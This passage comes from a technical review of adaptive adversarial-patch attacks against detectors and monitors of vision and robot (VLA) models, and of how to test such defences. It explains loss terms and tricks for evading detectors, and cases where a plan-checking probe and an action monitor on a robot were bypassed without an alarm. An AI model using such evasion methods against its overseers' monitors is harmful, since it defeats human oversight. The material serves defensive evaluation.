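$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the patch $p$ makes the model err badly, $S$ is the detector's average score on images with the patch, and $\lambda$ sets the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. With $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary attack. As $\lambda$ grows, the optimiser produces a patch that is less harmful but has a lower detector score.

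Researchers repeat the attack with many values of $\lambda$ and plot each patch's harm against its detection score. If some harmful patches have low scores, the detector is broken. If every patch with a low score is nearly harmless, the detector probably measures something the attack depends on.

The weighted sum can overstate the price of evasion, because it rewards lowering the score even when it is already below the alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and only three patches are possible:

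| Patch | Attempts that fail (%) | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 |
| B | 60 | 0.45 |
| C | 30 | 0.05 |

B is the best patch that raises no alarm. But if the attacker maximises the failure rate minus $w$ times the score, A beats B whenever $w$ is below 89, and C beats B whenever $w$ is above 75. No weight selects B, so the test would make evasion appear to lower the failure rate by 70 points when it only has to lower it by 40. Penalising only the part of the score above the threshold solves this. That part is 0.40 for A and zero for B and C, so any $w$ above 100 selects B.

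The most useful result is the share of attempts that fail without an alarm. This share cannot be calculated from separate failure and detection rates. If half of the attempts fail and half raise an alarm, the share of undetected failures could be anywhere between zero and 50 per cent, depending on how many attempts do both.

### Hard to attack, or only hard to optimise

A failed adaptive attack can mean that no harmful, undetected patch exists, or that the optimiser did not find one. Optimisers follow gradients, and many detectors contain steps that have no useful gradient. For example, if a detector raises an alarm when a region's entropy exceeds a threshold, a tiny change to the patch usually does not affect the alarm. The attacker can replace such a step with a smooth approximation, much as Wang and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's choice of bin with a probability-weighted average. The attacker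 can also try many variations of the patch without using gradients.

Randomness makes the gradient noisy, but an attacker can average it over many random draws, as expectation over transformation does for viewing angles. Randomness therefore helps only if no single patch evades every setting the detector might draw. It helps especially on video, because a patch that evades half of the settings would escape ten independent draws only about once in 1,000 times. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the general problem "obfuscated gradients" and warned that it creates a false sense of security.

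A robot model can look robust if it is tested only with weak attacks. Trinh and colleagues added faint noise to the input images of OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 96.5 per cent of attempts without the noise. Its success rate was 95.5 per cent under an attack that used 100 queries and no gradients, and 83.5 per cent under a single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 8/255. Ten smaller steps under the same limit reduced it to 18.2 per cent. Trinh and colleagues found no sign of hidden gradients and think the shape of the model's loss made the single step weak.

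### A history of broken detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten published detectors of adversarial images they tested, mostly by writing a new loss function that took the detector into account. The detectors had relied on properties of the attacks used in the original tests, which other adversarial images did not necessarily share. Deng and colleagues add that a few of the more promising detectors of that period forced the attacker to use more visible noise.

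Adaptive tests then became more common, but many were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors circumvented thirteen recent defences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so the attacker had to study each defence and choose a loss to suit it. A standard attack with one extra term may therefore not be enough to test a defence.

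Tramèr made a more general argument in 2022, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a classifier has a detector, and for any change to a clean image $x$ of size up to $\varepsilon$, either the label is right or the alarm goes off. Suppose also that $x$ itself raises no alarm. It is then possible to build a classifier that needs no alarm and is robust to changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$:

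1. Take the attacked image $\hat x$, which lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.
2. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that raises no alarm. There is at least one, because $x$ qualifies.
3. Return the label of the image found, $x'$. It is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$ and raises no alarm, so its label must be right.

The search would take far too long to run, hence the "nearly" in the title. But the argument can still be used to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 13 detectors and found that 11 of them, if they worked as claimed, would imply classifiers far more robust than any known.

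The proof also works for patches if we define the distance between two images as the number of patch-sized squares needed to cover every pixel where they differ. A detector that is robust to any two patches then implies a classifier that is robust to any one patch. This casts less doubt on patch detectors than the earlier result does on detectors of faint noise, because classifiers with some proven robustness to small patches, such as PatchCleanser, already exist. A claim of good patch detection is therefore not implausible in itself.

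For a robot, an action within some tolerance would replace the right label. The argument still holds if the detector also uses trusted joint readings, but the robust policy it implies would use them too. The argument doesn't rule out a detector like VPC, which compares the arm's position in the image with the position expected from its joint readings. But claiming that such a detector works against every pair of patches is as strong as claiming that the robot could act correctly despite any single patch.

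### Adaptive tests of patch detectors

Deng and colleagues suspected that patches would be easier to detect than faint noise, even when the attacker adapts to the detector. Their detector redraws the image from the classifier's description of it and raises an alarm if the redrawn image differs too much from the original. Since an alarm has no useful gradient, their adaptive attack penalised the difference between the two images, using 14 penalty weights from 0.5 to 10,000. They tested a standard convolutional network and two capsule networks, which group features into small matrices. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for patches covering 40 per cent of the image, because smaller patches rarely fooled the networks.

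| Network | Undetected success, ordinary attack (%) | Undetected success, best adaptive attack (%) | Successful attacks detected, ordinary (%) | Successful attacks detected, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 23.5 | 35.6 | 24 | 21 |
| Capsule | 27.1 | 47.2 | 52 | 17 |
| Improved capsule | 24.8 | 29.4 | 35 | 19 |

The detector kept some value, since it flagged about a fifth of the successful adaptive attacks and only 5 per cent of clean images. But a careful attacker would probably evade it more often. The ordinary attack gives zero weight to evading the detector, so its optimiser only has to fool the classifier and should succeed at least as often as an adaptive attack. Yet it fooled the convolutional network on 30.7 per cent of images, while the best adaptive attack did so on 44.9 per cent. The ordinary attack must have stopped well short of the best patch, and the adaptive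 attacks may have done so too.

Randomness seemed to work much better in a test reported in *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023). The method adds small "defensive patches" to the camera image to protect programs that find objects. One kind, the canary, is a picture of an animal such as a zebra. The program recognises it in a clean image but tends to miss it when an adversarial patch is nearby, so the alarm goes off if the program doesn't find it. The other kind, the woodpecker, counteracts the adversarial patch, and the alarm goes off if a person hidden by that patch reappears.

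For 488 images, they optimised adaptive patches against versions of the defence with and without a random choice:

| Defence | Possible settings | Images on which the attack evaded it | Average optimisation time per image (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed canary | 1 | 338 | 0.8 |
| Random canary | 6 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Fixed woodpecker | 1 | 228 | 0.7 |
| Random woodpecker | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

None of a further 200 patches made with a different attack evaded the random versions either. The attack that had no successes in 488 images probably has a true success rate below 0.6 per cent. Feng and colleagues take the result as strong evidence of robustness and point out that the attacks on the random versions took more than 37 and 18 days across all the images. But the attack on the random woodpecker had only about 30 per cent more time per image than the attack on the fixed one.

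It is also surprising that a choice between two positions, left and right, reduced the attack from 228 successes to none. The attacker added up the losses for all the settings, which can fail when the gradients of those losses conflict. Tae and Lee had this problem when they attacked several steps of $\pi_0$'s action generation together, and removing the conflict made their patches more effective. Nobody has reported removing the conflict in an attack on the random canaries and woodpeckers, so their robustness remains uncertain.

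Another test by Feng and colleagues is more convincing because it measures how much larger the attacker's patches must be to evade the defence. The defence places its own patches near faint traces of a hidden person in the program's output, so an attacker could try to erase those traces as well. On 40 images, this required attack patches almost five times as large, which on average covered slightly more area than the person they were meant to hide. A better optimiser might succeed with smaller patches, but it would have to shrink them a great deal.

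*SpaNN* describes a detector that counts clusters of strong activations at many thresholds, and tests it on patches optimised with the loss $(1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}+\gamma S$, where a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on evading the detector. The researchers made five patches for each of seven values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.95 to attack a program that finds people in photographs. As $\gamma$ rose, the patches lost their effect on the program faster than they escaped detection. This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak, because counting and clustering give an optimiser little guidance. The study also reports the rates of attack success and detection separately, so it is unclear how many attacks succeeded without being detected.

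The same patches reduced the detection rates of other detectors they were not designed to evade. For Jedi, which looks for high entropy, the rate fell well below what its paper reported for adaptive attacks. Part of the drop is harmless, because Jedi raised an alarm in this test only if removing the suspicious region changed the program's output, so it could not detect a patch that had no effect.

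### What the re-evaluation found

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on a range of defences for programs that detect people, and concluded that such attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. They report the results as a chart, and the table gives their explanations. SAC is a network trained to outline patches, Z-Mask looks for unusually strong activations, and DIFFender uses a diffusion model to find and repair suspicious areas.

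| Defence | Against adaptive attacks | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Easily bypassed | None given |
| LGS | More easily bypassed | A smoother patch avoids the sharp edges it looks for |
| NutNet | More affected than DIFFender | It lacks DIFFender's randomness |
| DIFFender | Less affected | Randomness makes the patch harder to optimise |
| PAD | Largely unaffected | The attack is hard to optimise through a large segmentation model |
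| Jedi, Z-Mask | Relatively robust | Removing the property they look for weakens the patch |

The explanations for PAD and DIFFender concern the optimiser, so they do not rule out a harmful patch that evades these methods, and a better attack could overturn the result. PAD is also hard to test because it is slow. At 30 seconds per image, the 204,800 queries that *Hidden in Plain Sight* allows for one patch would take 71 days. A robot could not use PAD at that speed, and a faster version would be easier to attack.

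The explanation for Jedi and Z-Mask is better evidence of real robustness, because it implies that an attack needs the property these detectors measure. Tarchoun and colleagues also found that low-entropy patches lost most of their effect on an image classifier. This may not hold for robots. LGS did worse than guessing against three patches on OpenVLA, none of which was designed to evade it, so smooth patches can harm that model. Nobody has measured how much harm a low-entropy patch can do to a VLA.

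### Adaptive tests on robots

The clearest failure on a robot model involved text. Trinh and colleagues tested a probe that checks whether the robot's written plan fits the instruction. When they swapped the object in the plan for a random one, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. When they also put the correct object's name back elsewhere in the plan, the AUROC fell to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. In live runs, the altered attack reduced task success by about as much as the original, some 8 percentage points, but the share of flagged cases fell from 98.9 to 5.5 per cent. The probe flagged clean cases about as often, at 6.3 per cent. The attacker could evade the probe without weakening the attack because the probe checked for a word that the attack did not need to remove.

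They also attacked a monitor that combines this probe with a check for unusual actions, using faint noise and adding a penalty for unusual actions to the attack's loss. As the penalty grew, detection got worse and a larger share of attempts succeeded without an alarm. Again, there was no sign that evading the monitor weakened the attack.

VPC did much better. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports two adaptive versions of UADA. One penalises changes to the visual tokens of the real arm. The other assumes full knowledge of the detector and penalises the VPC score itself. With a small penalty, both attacks remained effective, but the patch from the version that targets the score was still easy to detect. With a large penalty, both attacks lost most of their effect and became about as harmful as random noise.

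The VPC score changes smoothly with the pixels, and the defence itself uses the gradient to locate the patch. The attacker therefore had useful gradients, so the attacker's failure is less likely to be an artefact than it would be against a detector built on counts or random choices. The patch also has to work over a whole attempt, during which the arm moves and the expected arm region moves with it.

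But the evidence is narrow. Both tests used OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, where VPC, at its usual threshold, detects 99.8 per cent of frames attacked with ordinary patches. It detects 91.8 per cent on the Long suite and between 92 and 96 per cent on $\pi_0$. The study shows the adaptive results only as curves. The penalty also applied to the whole score, not just the part above the threshold, so a patch like B in the earlier example could have gone unnoticed.

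The choice of UADA also favours the detector. UADA works largely by creating robot-like features in the wrong place, which is what VPC measures. An attack that works differently might lose much less of its effect when modified to evade the detector. VLA-Hijack, which weakens the features of the real arm and disturbs the whole image, would be a harder test, and so would a texture on the object the robot has to grasp. The two tests also do not show what happens when a patch overlaps the arm, a known blind spot of the score.

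The evidence for the other two robot defences is weaker. Horiba and colleagues report no adaptive test in their main evaluation, and they leave attacks outside the probe's training data to future work. Their probe is a weighted sum of features, so an adaptive test would be easy to run and interpret.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated RECLAIM on four existing attacks, all designed before RECLAIM existed, and their summary of the results mentions no attacker who knows the method. RECLAIM edits regions that attract steady attention, so its robustness depends on whether a patch can do harm without attracting much of it. Lu and colleagues give some reason to think it can, since their attack worked almost as well when they removed the part of their loss that rewards attention to the patch. But Xu and colleagues found that a patch can draw attention even when the loss doesn't reward it. An adaptive attack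 that penalises attention to the patch would show which effect is stronger.

### How certificates escape the contest

A certificate covers every patch within the size limit, including those designed with full knowledge of the defence, so the defender doesn't need to guess which loss the attacker will use. CertVLA, for example, can prove that an action stays within a tolerance of the one predicted with the patch hidden.

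The attacker can still violate the guarantee's conditions, for example by using a larger patch or a second one, or try to make the check fail. If the check fails, the attacker cannot control a certified action, but the robot may have no certified action to carry out.

Ordinary comparisons can also make certified methods look worse than they are. Zheng and colleagues tested two on YOLOv3, a program that finds objects, with one standard patch per image. Average precision was about 69 per cent with the certified methods and about 87 per cent with PAD and NutNet. But the patches were not adaptive. When the attacker adapts, the certified methods keep their guarantee, within their limits, while the scores of PAD and NutNet may fall.

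### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would first show that the optimiser works. With no penalty on the detector's score, the adaptive attack should do as much harm as the best known ordinary attack. More optimisation steps and larger patches should not make it weaker. An attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them, since that would suggest the detector hides its gradients. If the detector uses random choices, testers should also attack a fixed version. They should then try to reduce conflicts between gradients before concluding that no patch can evade every setting.

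The test should include attacks that harm the model in different ways. For VPC, that means at least one that creates false arm features, one that disturbs the whole image and one that changes how the target object looks. Testers should let the attacker choose the patch's position, size and shape within stated limits. They should also optimise several patches for each setting, because patches made with the same loss can differ greatly in their effect.

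The operator should set the alarm threshold using clean data and keep it fixed during the attack. The main result should be the share of whole attempts in which the robot fails without an alarm early enough to help, since an alarm after the gripper has closed may come too late. Testing an unoptimised patch in the same place would show how much of the harm comes from covering part of the scene. If the defence also repairs the image, the attacker should target the repair as well as the alarm. Ideally, people other than the defence's designers would carry out the attack, because designers have less reason to look for a stronger attack once their own fails.

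Finally, some tests should use printed patches and a real robot, with enough attempts to reveal rare failures. If none of 300 attacked attempts ends in an undetected failure, the true rate for that attack is probably below 1 per cent. CertVLA made only ten attempts per condition on a real arm. Even if none of them ended in an undetected failure, the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent.
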